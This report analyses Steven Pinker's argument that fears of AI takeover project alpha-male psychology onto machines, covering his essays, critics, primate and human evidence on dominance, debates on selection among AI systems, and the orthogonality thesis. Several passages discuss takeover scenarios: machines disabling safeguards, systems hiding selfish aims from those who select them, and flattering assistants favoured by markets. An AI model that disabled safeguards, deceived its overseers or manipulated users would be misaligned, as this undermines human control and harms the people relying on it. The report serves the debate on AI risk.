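# Steven Pinker's argument that fears of AI takeover project alpha-male psychology onto machines

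## What Pinker argued, and where

Steven Pinker is an experimental psychologist at Harvard University who studies visual cognition, language and social relations. His popular books include *The Language Instinct*, *How the Mind Works* and *Enlightenment Now*. Since 2014 he has also argued that people who fear a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) "project" the psychology of the alpha male onto the idea of intelligence. In his view, they imagine that a very intelligent machine would want rank and control, as a dominant male primate does, although intelligence alone doesn't imply such desires. This report calls his claim the projection argument.

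*Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A *takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against human wishes, with or without mass killing. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, similarly defined it as anything that could cause extinction or "the irreversible decline of civilization". A nuclear war could be an existential risk without an AI takeover. People who worry about takeover usually count it as an existential risk because they expect the loss of control to be permanent.

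### The comment of 2014

Pinker's first remarks were prompted by the stir around *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book from Oxford University Press by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and the founding director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage (2015), in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, described the book's subject as the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilization. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, which became famous, a machine with the job of making paperclips uses up its raw materials and then turns to any other atoms within reach, including those of human beings. In 2014 Elon Musk, head of the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".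 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted both remarks and disagreed with them in his 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

The warnings also bothered the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose response appeared on 14 November 2014 on Edge, John Brockman's website of talks and essays by scientists. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the story surrounding the algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. He compared the story, in which machines are becoming a superior form of life, to religious belief in a being that will one day hold supreme power. He argued that swarms of cheap killer drones would do the same harm whether teenagers, terrorists or a computer program sent them out, so society should worry about the drones and how to control them, and the AI is a distraction.

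Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words. Pinker sent one, and so did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was to become one of his main opponents. Pinker's point differed from Lanier's. Lanier doubted that there was any such thing as AI to be afraid of. Pinker was willing to suppose superhumanly intelligent robots and asked why they would want to depose their masters or take over the world. Intelligence, he wrote, is the ability to find novel means to a goal, and the goal itself is "extraneous to the intelligence". Despots and serial killers do exist, but he traced them to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". The passage began with the words "The other problem with AGI dystopias", as Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduces it, so it was the second of two objections. (AGI, artificial general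 intelligence, is the usual name for a system that can handle the whole range of human intellectual tasks.)

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe, replied within four days. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) quoted the alpha-male passage, agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and denied that the case for worry had ever depended on power-hungry robots. The two sides disagreed about what people who worry about AI believe.

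### The essay of 2015

Edge's annual question to its contributors for 2015 was what they thought about machines that think. Pinker (2015) answered with *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, which put the alpha-male passage in a broader context. Later writers have mostly quoted this version.

Pinker began with the computational theory of mind, which he has defended for most of his career. On this theory, beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation, and motivation is a kind of feedback and control, as when a thermostat acts on the gap between the measured temperature and the setting. (The thermostat is a standard example, not Pinker's own.) The theory allows that a human-made device could in principle match and exceed the human mind, which Pinker accepts. It also separates knowledge and inference from the control of behaviour, so more of one need not bring more of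 the other. His separation of intelligence from goals therefore follows from a general theory of mind, and he did not invent it to calm fears about robots.

The essay doubts, on economic grounds, that anyone will build such a device. A program that drives or predicts epidemics has no use for the human wish to attract a mate, just as engineers had no need to copy the horse when they invented the car. Pinker expected that nobody would sustain the effort and money needed to copy human abilities in full. He likened the current fears to those about the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates that people feared would bring down computer systems on 1 January 2000.

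He then gave his reasons for calm. He first argued that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been, and that recent advances had shallow roots. Next he said that roboticists would build in safeguards as a matter of course, with the same common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters. In the same paragraph he took up the worry that a system might be so good at reaching one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it trampled on others, such as human safety. He replied that progress was slow and that people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

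He asked only then whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards. He replied, "Why would it want to?" and followed with the passage on alpha males.

Readers who know only the famous sentence may take it for Pinker's whole answer to the risks of AI. In the 2015 essay, Pinker used it only to explain why a machine would not work against the precautions its builders had fitted. He had already replied, on other grounds, to the example of an energy-hungry machine with harmful side effects. Critics who object that Pinker forgot about badly chosen goals are therefore wrong about the essay, though they may well find his reply too thin. Pinker's argument about safeguards is more open to criticism. He assumed that a machine could want to switch off a safeguard only out of something like a taste for dominance, and he did not consider whether it might do so because the safeguard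 stood in the way of an ordinary task.

At the end of this part of the essay, Pinker found it telling that the prophets of doom never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. He also considered a human villain who builds an army of destructive robots. That person would need to combine a thirst for pointless murder with technical brilliance, recruit perfectly loyal and competent accomplices, and be lucky enough to avoid detection and blunders. Because the probabilities of all these conditions multiply, he thought the danger was real in theory but low on any sensible list of worries.

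### The argument in other hands

A songwriter who answered the same Edge question in 2015 was already quoting the phrase, in a piece on why people who have lost their old gods expect new ones. Around 2016 Pinker recorded a two-minute talk for Big Think, a website of short videos by experts. Big Think's *Steven Pinker* lists it under a title about what "our fears of the robopocalypse reveal", with a blurb about whether "alpha male scientists" are "just projecting". In the Edge texts, Pinker wrote that AI dystopias project a certain psychology, which is a remark about the content of the stories. The blurb makes the claim more personal by applying it to the scientists who tell them.

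Shermer brought the argument to a larger audience in his 2017 Scientific American column. He gave four reasons to doubt doomsday scenarios: they require a long chain of ifs; slow progress leaves time for checks; they draw a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence; and a machine that wants something must have emotions, and so would be open to reward and punishment. He quoted Pinker's 2015 essay to support the third reason, but changed the argument in two ways. He left out the question about safeguards, so the alpha-male passage became a reply to doomsday scenarios in general. He also reported Pinker as suggesting that it was "equally possible" for AI to develop along female lines, whereas Pinker had complained only that nobody considered the possibility, without saying how likely it was.

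Shermer's point about emotions is also hard to reconcile with the theory that Pinker's essay starts from, that motivation is a kind of feedback and control. If that theory is right, a machine can pursue a goal, in the only sense that matters for safety, without feeling anything. Torres called the argument in Shermer's related article for *Skeptic* a jumble of misconstrued ideas with little bearing on actual AI safety research.

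### *Enlightenment Now* and *Possible Minds*

Pinker's fullest treatment came in 2018, in the chapter "Existential Threats" of *Enlightenment Now*, a book about the long-run improvement of human life. Popular Science printed an adaptation from the book, *We're told to fear robots*, in its Spring 2018 issue. In the adaptation, Pinker doesn't mention alpha males or women, and instead diagnoses two fallacies in fears of AI.

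The first fallacy is the confusion of intelligence with motivation. Pinker kept his 2014 definition here almost word for word but changed his account of where the human drive comes from. He now wrote that intelligence in *Homo sapiens* is a product of natural selection, "an inherently competitive process", and that in human brains reasoning therefore comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, though the bundling varies from person to person. The contrast is now between evolved and designed minds, sex is no longer part of it, and amassing resources has been added to dominance as an evolved goal. To show that intelligence can come with other goals, Pinker cited the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, cheerful creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to cook themselves for human diners. A designed intelligence, he wrote, could just as easily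 think like a shmoo. The example shows that an intelligent being without ambition is conceivable, but gives no reason to expect that engineers will produce one.

The second fallacy is to treat intelligence as a single substance that, in large enough amounts, lets an agent solve any problem. Pinker described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. He argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, one domain at a time, and that a faster processor does not speed up events in the world. He therefore doubted that "artificial general intelligence" was even a coherent idea, and he knew of no project to build it.

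He also argued that even a machine with a will to power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent program that designs a better chip but still needs somebody to manufacture it, in plants that require energy, materials from all over the world and highly controlled rooms. Pinker's remedy for a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer was "Don't build one."

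The adaptation also gives a new answer to the worry about a machine with a harmful goal, which Pinker called the value alignment problem. He gave the standard examples of an AI that keeps up the water level behind a dam and drowns a town, one that turns the reachable universe into paperclips, and one that makes people happy by putting them on dopamine drips. In 2015 he had answered this kind of worry by pointing to the time available. Now he called the scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands an elementary instruction. Engineers could not forget to install the ability to weigh conflicting goals, he wrote, because "it *is* intelligence".

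In January 2019, Pinker replied to an article that Torres had published in *Salon*. His reply, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Pinker, 2019), referred readers to the book's "Existential Threats" chapter for his arguments on AI. He called the threat "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it, citing a list of names and a survey in the book. Torres had objected to the inclusion of Russell on that list.

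The last text in the sequence is *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker's essay for *Possible Minds* (2019). Brockman edited the collection around the work of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Pinker reused much of the 2018 text but left out its livelier touches, including the shmoos. The alpha male appears only in Brockman's introduction, which quotes the old sentence. Pinker used Wiener's work to state the difference between intelligence and motivation more neatly. He argued that Turing explained computation and Wiener explained control, and that people who fear subjugation by machines confuse the two. He also distinguished more plainly than before between the older fear that computers will enslave people in a quest for domination and the newer fear that they will subjugate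 people by accident while pursuing some goal. He called both fears "chimerical".

In this essay, Pinker put a new emphasis on society. He argued that prophets of technological doom forget that norms and institutions are causes too. His evidence on political repression was that freedom of thought varies across countries and centuries with norms and laws and hardly at all with technology. Governments jailed and guillotined thinkers when people still wrote with quills, and the countries at the technological frontier now score highest on indexes of democracy. His evidence on machines was the record of accidents. Death rates in industry, in the home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is good evidence that societies learn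 from frequent, small-scale harms. It bears less directly on a harm that might happen once, and for that case Pinker relied on his expectation that AI would arrive in small steps, with tests at each.

He also argued that the machine learning of the day worked only when the training sets were huge, the measure of success was immediate and the task required no abstract reasoning. None of these programs, he noted, had made a move towards taking over the lab. He was describing the systems of 2019, and later systems may or may not fit the description.

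Pinker returned to the subject in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and in 2026 letters with the blogger Scott Alexander. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes him as saying it is a mistake to expect an intelligent tool to develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

### The argument in numbered premises

Across these texts the wording shifts and the reasoning stays much the same. The projection argument has four steps:

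1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and the goals are separate from it.
2. The drive to dominate others, that is, to gain rank or control over them by force or threat, is a product of natural selection and is strongest in males.
3. Takeover scenarios need machines to have that drive.
4. So the scenarios rest on projection: the people who tell them have read the psychology of dominant males into the idea of intelligence.

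Premise 1 is partly a definition, but it also makes the substantive claim that no particular goal follows from being intelligent, which MIRI accepted at once. Premise 2 is a claim about human evolution. Pinker made a stronger form of it in 2014 and 2015, when he spoke of testosterone and alpha males, and a weaker form in 2018 and 2019, when he spoke of a competitive process that shaped the whole species. The weaker form doesn't depend on a large difference between the sexes, although his jibe at male prophets does.

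Together, premises 1 and 2 show that a designed machine need not have a drive to dominate. They do not show that it will lack one, since a designer could install the drive or training could produce it. They also do not address whether a machine without the drive could still take over. The argument relies on premise 3 to rule that out, and Pinker gave premise 3 the least support. In each version, he asked why a machine would want to take over and treated the question as if it had no good answer. If it has one, the conclusion fails even though intelligence and goals are separate and the lust for power is inherited from primates.

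Step 4 also includes a diagnosis of other people's motives, which is not enough on its own to support the argument, because something can be dangerous even if people fear it for a silly reason.

Beside the four steps stand three supporting claims, which Pinker used against dangers that involve no lust for power:

- A clever machine would not pursue one goal absurdly, because balancing goals and understanding what people mean are part of intelligence. He made this case in 2018.
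- Builders will fit safeguards in time, because AI develops step by step and engineers test what they make. He argued this in 2015 and gave it its historical backing in 2019.
- There is no single general intelligence to scale up, only many skills that depend on different kinds of knowledge. The 2015 essay has a hint of this in the car and the horse, and the full statement came in 2018.

These claims are logically independent of the projection argument. Someone could reject that argument and still think engineers will be careful enough, or accept it and still worry about the machine at the dam. The claim about general intelligence, if correct, would do more to answer fears of takeover than either of the others, because there would be no superintelligence whose motives anyone had to guess.

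## Where the drive to dominate comes from, and who fears machines

Premise 2 of the projection argument is that natural selection produced the drive to dominate others and made it strongest in males. Pinker spent little time defending this, since most evolutionary psychologists already believed it. John Tooby, an anthropologist who helped found evolutionary psychology, explained fears of AI in much the same way in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, his answer to the 2015 Edge question. Tooby (2015) wrote that humans evolved to deal with particular problems, and so "our imaginations project primate dominance dramas onto AIs".

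Tooby's reassurance about AI came with a condition that Pinker left out. He wrote that animals have motives tied to a picture of the world and can act on them, whereas the AIs of the day had at most trivial motives and a narrow set of actions. He thought it would be insane to give them more. His reassurance therefore applies only while AIs remain this limited.

### Why rank often pays males more

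The usual explanation starts with the fact that an egg takes more resources to make than a sperm. In mammals, pregnancy and nursing follow, so a female can raise only a limited number of young however many mates she has. A male can father more young with each additional mate. Some males therefore have many offspring and others none, and a male stands to gain more than a female would by defeating rivals. Over many generations, this favours size, weapons and a readiness to compete in males. Biologists call the theory the Darwin-Bateman paradigm, after Darwin and Angus Bateman, a geneticist who counted the offspring of fruit flies in the 1940s.

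The theory attributes the drive to dominate to unequal reproductive payoffs, so females should compete more than males in species where they have more to gain. Reproduction is more unequal among males in most species, as Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues (2026) note in *The legacy of privilege*, but the reverse isn't rare. Male seahorses and pipefishes can put more care into their young than females do, and where that happens the females compete for mates. Among meerkats, a few dominant females have most of the young, and females compete intensely to become dominant.

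Which sex dominates also varies among primates. In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) gathered 253 studies of 121 species and looked at who won conflicts between males and females. Of the 151 populations with counts, males virtually always won in 25, females virtually always won in 20, and neither sex had so clear an advantage in the other 106. Males tended to win in species that live on the ground, in species where one male mates with several females, and especially where males weigh over 1.5 times as much as females. Men outweigh women by much less than that. But strict male dominance occurred mainly among the great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the branch of primates that includes humans.

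These counts concern clashes between the sexes, but Pinker's alpha male competes mostly with other males. The firmest human evidence of that competition is homicide, because police and coroners record killings more reliably than anyone records insults. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) estimated that 81 percent of the people killed in 2021 were men or boys. The 2019 edition found that men also make up roughly nine in ten suspects. In their 1988 book *Homicide*, the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson compared records from many societies and found that in all of them, men killed men far more often than women killed women. They noticed that many of these killings began with a slight or a trivial quarrel between men with little to lose, which fits a contest over rank better than a contest over goods.

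The sex difference in lethal violence is large and old, but it is a difference between small minorities, because the great majority of men never kill anyone. Men are the main killers almost everywhere, yet the rate of killing varies enormously between countries, so law and custom greatly influence what the drive to dominate, if there is one, leads to.

### Testosterone, and the other way to the top

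Pinker traced despots and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits". Testosterone shapes the male body before birth and again at puberty, but its link with aggression in adults is much weaker than he implied. Shawn Geniole and colleagues pooled the human studies in 2020 and found a very weak correlation, about 0.05, between a person's usual testosterone level and aggression. When experimenters gave people extra testosterone, the average effect on aggression was about as small and could have been zero.

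Testosterone seems to make people care more about status. In 2010 Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues gave 121 women either testosterone or a placebo and had them play a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The women on testosterone made fairer offers, perhaps because being rejected is humiliating. Women who believed they had taken testosterone made meaner offers, whether or not they had. Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues ran a related game with 40 men in 2016. Testosterone made the men punish stingy partners harder and reward generous partners more, both of which are ways of looking important. These experiments were small and used modest sums of money, and they don't rule out that testosterone wires the brain for rivalry early in life, but they do count against the idea that it drives people to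 conquer others.

People can also gain high standing without frightening anyone. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which is rank that others concede out of fear, from prestige, which is deference they give freely. They explained prestige by the human habit of learning from one another. A young hunter who wants to learn from the best hunter in the camp needs to watch him up close, and offers him small favours, attention and respect in return. People avoid a dominant person's gaze, but they seek out and copy a prestigious person. Other apes learn far less from one another, so they have much dominance and little or no prestige.

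Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues later tested whether both routes work, in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). They had 191 strangers solve a problem in small groups and measured who swayed each group's answer. People whom the others rated as forceful and intimidating had more influence, and so did people rated as skilled and worth listening to.

The distinction weakens one step in Pinker's argument. He inferred that machines won't end up in charge because they won't have the alpha male's drive, but the alpha male's method is only one way people come to be in charge. Another is leverage, which Huchard and colleagues define in their glossary as the power an animal has over others when it holds something they want and can't take by force, such as skill or information. An AI system that people consult because it is usually right would have leverage and something like prestige, without wanting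 either. This would become a takeover only if people could no longer stop deferring to the system.

### Women as the counterexample

Pinker offered women as proof that a mind can be fully intelligent and have "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization". The part his argument needs is true. Women are on average as intelligent as men but commit about a tenth of the killings, so high intelligence doesn't bring a taste for violence with it.

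The phrase "along female lines" claims more, because it treats mildness as inherently female. Spotted hyenas are the standard exception. They live in strictly ranked clans, and cubs inherit their mother's rank. Daughters usually stay in the clan and keep that rank for life, while sons usually leave and lose it. Mosna and colleagues followed 2,743 hyenas over 29 years and eight generations in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater to see how this affects the benefits of rank.

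Mosna and colleagues used an index that is zero when every animal reproduces at the same rate and rises as a few animals take a larger share. Measured by offspring per year, males were the more unequal sex (0.41 against 0.19 for females), as the Darwin-Bateman paradigm predicts. Over a whole reproductive life, the sexes were about equally unequal. Measured by grandoffspring, females were far more unequal (3.53 against 1.91 for males), and the gap was wider still for great-grandoffspring. About 6 percent of the females accounted for half of all great-grandoffspring. In each of the eight clans, the female with the most living descendants had at some time held the alpha position. The researchers suggest that this inherited privilege may explain why females are the more competitive sex in some species. They measured reproduction rather than aggression, so the link to competitiveness is an inference,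 as is usual in arguments about males.

Bonobos are closer relatives. Their males are larger than females, as in chimpanzees, yet females often get their way. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, combined 30 years of records from six wild communities and found that males gave in to females in 61 percent of 1,786 conflicts. The figure ranged from 18 to 100 percent across communities and years. The researchers tested three explanations and found support for one, that females have more power where they form coalitions more often. Males were the target in 85 percent of those coalitions. The evidence is a correlation across communities, so it may instead be that powerful females find it easier to form coalitions. Either way, female bonobos gain rank by threat when they outnumber their opponents, which psychologists would call dominance.

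Hyenas and bonobos suggest that females fight for rank when it benefits them and are mild when it brings them little. If so, supposing that AI will develop "along female lines," as Pinker puts it, means supposing that it will develop in conditions where control over others brings no advantage. People who fear an AI takeover deny that it will.

European history offers a test with humans, though only a few dozen unusual ones. In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) asked whether states were more peaceful under women. They studied 193 reigns in 18 European polities between 1480 and 1913, 18 percent of them held by queens, and recorded which polities were at war each year. A simple comparison could mislead, since a court might have accepted a queen only in quiet times, or only in a crisis. Dube and Harish therefore used two accidents of birth in the previous monarchs' family. A queen was less likely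 to follow if their firstborn child was a boy, and more likely if the monarch had a sister. Neither accident should otherwise have much to do with the chance of war, so differences in war associated with them can be attributed to the ruler's sex.

Polities under queens went to war more often. An earlier draft of the study put the difference at 27 percent and called it a doubling of the average rate, which makes sense only if the figure is in percentage points. Other powers were more likely to attack a single queen than a single king, and may have seen her as an easy target. Married queens were more likely to attack than married kings. Dube and Harish attribute this to queens tending to give their husbands a share in the work of ruling, which kings seldom did with their wives.

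The study covers only about 35 queens' reigns, and the queens' ministers and generals were nearly all men. A monarch's sister might also have affected war in other ways, such as through a marriage alliance or a quarrel over the succession. The results suggest that rulers went to war for reasons that came with the position, and that a ruler didn't need a male temperament to act on them. They don't show that women like war more than men do. Pinker could answer that queens shared the evolved psychology of a competitive species, and under his 2018 version of premise 2, which dropped the emphasis on males, they did. But then he could no longer use women as an example of minds without the drive to dominate.

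So women show that great intelligence can exist without a lust for conquest, but their example gives no reason to think that machines will turn out that way. Selection shaped women's temperament, as it did men's, and an AI system has a history of its own. This leads to the objection to premise 2.

### Could selection among AI systems breed the drive?

Pinker wrote in 2018 that the desire to dominate comes from a competitive process. If so, machines with no primate past may still acquire that desire through competition.

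Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI systems. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals in a population differ, some variants survive and multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes or flesh. AI systems differ from one another, some spread widely while others disappear, and developers copy features of the successful ones into the next. Selection typically favours creatures that look after themselves at the expense of other species, so Hendrycks argued that the AI systems that last will tend to have undesirable traits. Altruism evolves in nature under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated exchange of favours,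 and he doubted that those would hold between humans and much more capable machines.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. Its examples include an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret. The word describes an effect, as it does when biologists call a gene selfish, so such a system might have no ambition at all. This makes the argument harder to dismiss as projection, since it doesn't attribute an alpha male's psychology to machines. It also makes the argument less frightening, since a system that is selfish only in this sense needn't resist being switched off.

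The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the fullest reply. *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argues that they are too weak to support the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders chose the gentle animals and killed or kept apart the ones that bit people. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that the difference is crucial when predicting selfishness, because breeding produces whatever the breeder wants.

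Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test, house cats are only half domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, and AI systems were fully domesticated when the two wrote. People decided which systems to train, release and retire, and GPT-4 was not bringing about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich give other reasons why AI is a poor case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers make changes with some idea of what they will do. Engineers also borrow ideas across rival product lines, so there is no clean tree of descent, and they sometimes redesign from scratch where evolution would have to proceed in small steps.

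They don't claim that this makes AI safe. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them in the full technical sense. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Blind selection would then take over, and the danger would be grave.

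One open point in the exchange concerns markets. Boudry and Friederich say that ruthless commercial competition isn't blind selection, because buyers and firms choose with some foresight. But Darwin, whom they discuss, described a middle case called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and over generations produce a breed that nobody planned. Millions of customers choosing among AI products are more like that than like a careful dog breeder. If people prefer the assistant that flatters them or that they find hardest to give up, firms will produce more of it without anyone having decided to increase its hold on people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is concerned with this kind of drift, and the comparison with dogs doesn't rule it out.

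The other point is that a system could deceive its breeders, who can select only on what they see. A clever system that understood the criteria could hide its selfishness until it was safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument risks being circular, because a system that hides selfish aims already has them, so deception can't explain where they came from. They are right about that, but the worry remains if the aims have some other source. They expressly set aside the leading candidate, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. A model trained on human writing might also pick up human ambitions from it.

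The debate revived in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and a computer scientist, largely sided with Hendrycks in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. They argued that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. According to an account of the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary, such AI could also evolve faster than any animal because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design without waiting for lucky mutations. They want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralized and absolute.

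Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a commentary in the journal. He welcomed the distinction as a version of his own between domestication and going feral. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he wrote that most of the cutting-edge techniques the three describe belong on the breeder's side. Developers already run cycles of variation and selection on prompts and whole models, but they define the benchmarks and decide what survives. He thought the three had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry noted that he agreed with them about the danger of uncontrolled evolution. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cheap precautions where harm may be irreversible.

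They disagree about timing and the burden of proof but agree on the mechanism, and their agreement helps Pinker less than it may seem to. Boudry shares Pinker's view that dominance comes from blind selection and that today's AI hasn't undergone it, but he adds the condition that humans must keep deciding which systems get copied. Pinker stated no such condition because he presented premise 2 as a fact about one species' past.

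### Projection as a claim about the worriers

Pinker attributes the fear of an AI takeover to a mistake by the people who feel it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which attacks a belief by explaining how people came to hold it.

Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the usual form of a debunking argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process doesn't track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the person isn't justified in holding the belief. Suppose a man refuses to board a plane because he dreamed that it would crash. He would have had the dream whatever the state of the plane, so it gives him no good reason to stay at home.

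Even if Pinker is right that fears of AI takeover project alpha-male psychology onto machines, that doesn't show the fears are false. A debunking argument removes a person's reason for a belief, and it works only if the person has no other reason. Suppose a man believes his plane will crash because he dreamed it. Discrediting the dream removes his reason, but the plane may still crash. If a mechanic has found a crack in the wing, the dream no longer matters to whether the man should fly, and continuing to discuss it would be a way of avoiding the mechanic's evidence.

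Pinker's projection argument has force against people who got their fear of AI from films about robot uprisings, as some may well have. Others, MIRI among them, give reasons that mention no desire for power. Those reasons may be bad, but that depends on how goal-directed systems behave, not on the psychology of the people who offer them.

Pinker also needs evidence that male rivalry causes the fear, but he offered only his jibe at male prophets. If he were right, men would probably feel the fear more than women. Most prominent worriers are men, but so are most AI researchers and most prominent sceptics, including Pinker, so it is more useful to compare men and women in the same position.

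The Pew Research Center compared men's and women's views in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who work on AI or study it. Men were more optimistic than women in both groups. Among the public, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was wider among the experts, at 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women. Scott Alexander complained in 2026 about being told that only men are afraid of AI, and these results support his complaint.

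The poll undercuts the assumption that alarm about AI is a male trait, but it doesn't refute Pinker outright. Pew asked about the effect of AI in general, and a woman who answers gloomily may be thinking of jobs, fake images or her children's schooling rather than a takeover. Pinker was also talking about a small group of prophets, whose motives might differ from those of the public.

They also fit an older pattern. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1994 that American women rated almost every hazard on a long list, including nuclear waste and pesticides, as riskier than men did. Much of the gap came from about 30 percent of the white men, who rated everything as very safe. These men tended to be better educated, richer and more trusting of experts and institutions than the rest of the sample. A critic of Pinker could use this finding to dismiss confidence about new technology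 as the outlook of comfortable men whom it has seldom harmed, but that would be no better an argument about AI than his remark about alpha males.

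## Whether intelligence brings goals with it

Premise 1 of the projection argument is that intelligence is skill at reaching goals and that the goals are separate from it. Many of the people Pinker criticises agree. Before Pinker's 2014 comment on Edge, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) had called this idea the orthogonality thesis and made it part of the case for worrying about AI.

### The thesis and its hedges

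Bostrom, a leading figure among those worried about AI, began his 2012 argument with a warning much like Pinker's against reading human motives into machines. He argued that human minds form one small cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and probably never asked why a giant insect would. An alien, having evolved, might care about food, injury or its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

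Bostrom defined the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." The axes are like those of a graph, where you can't work out a point's height from its horizontal position. He also put it less technically, saying that "more or less any final goal" could "in principle" go with "more or less any level of intelligence". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach another goal. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

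Decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, shows why the two might come apart. In its standard model, an agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, and estimates the probability P(*o* | *a*) that an action *a* would lead to it. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent becomes more intelligent by predicting better, which improves P, and by considering more actions. Neither change affects U. If someone put a minus sign in front of U, the agent would pursue the opposite result just as competently. However, neural networks don't have neatly separated P and U, so the formula shows that the separation is coherent, but not that every intelligent system has it.

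Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals. A system may also need some processing power before it makes sense to say it has a goal. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gets some support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact there is, including facts about good and evil, without wanting anything new. But Bostrom avoided relying on Hume. He argued that even if some beliefs can motivate action, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be highly intelligent without forming such beliefs. It might even be built so strangely that it has nothing we would recognise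 as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separated intelligence from the richer sense of rationality that judges what an agent cares about. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because such a man could still be superb at planning, and skill at planning determines how much an agent can do.

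### The same premise, used for opposite purposes

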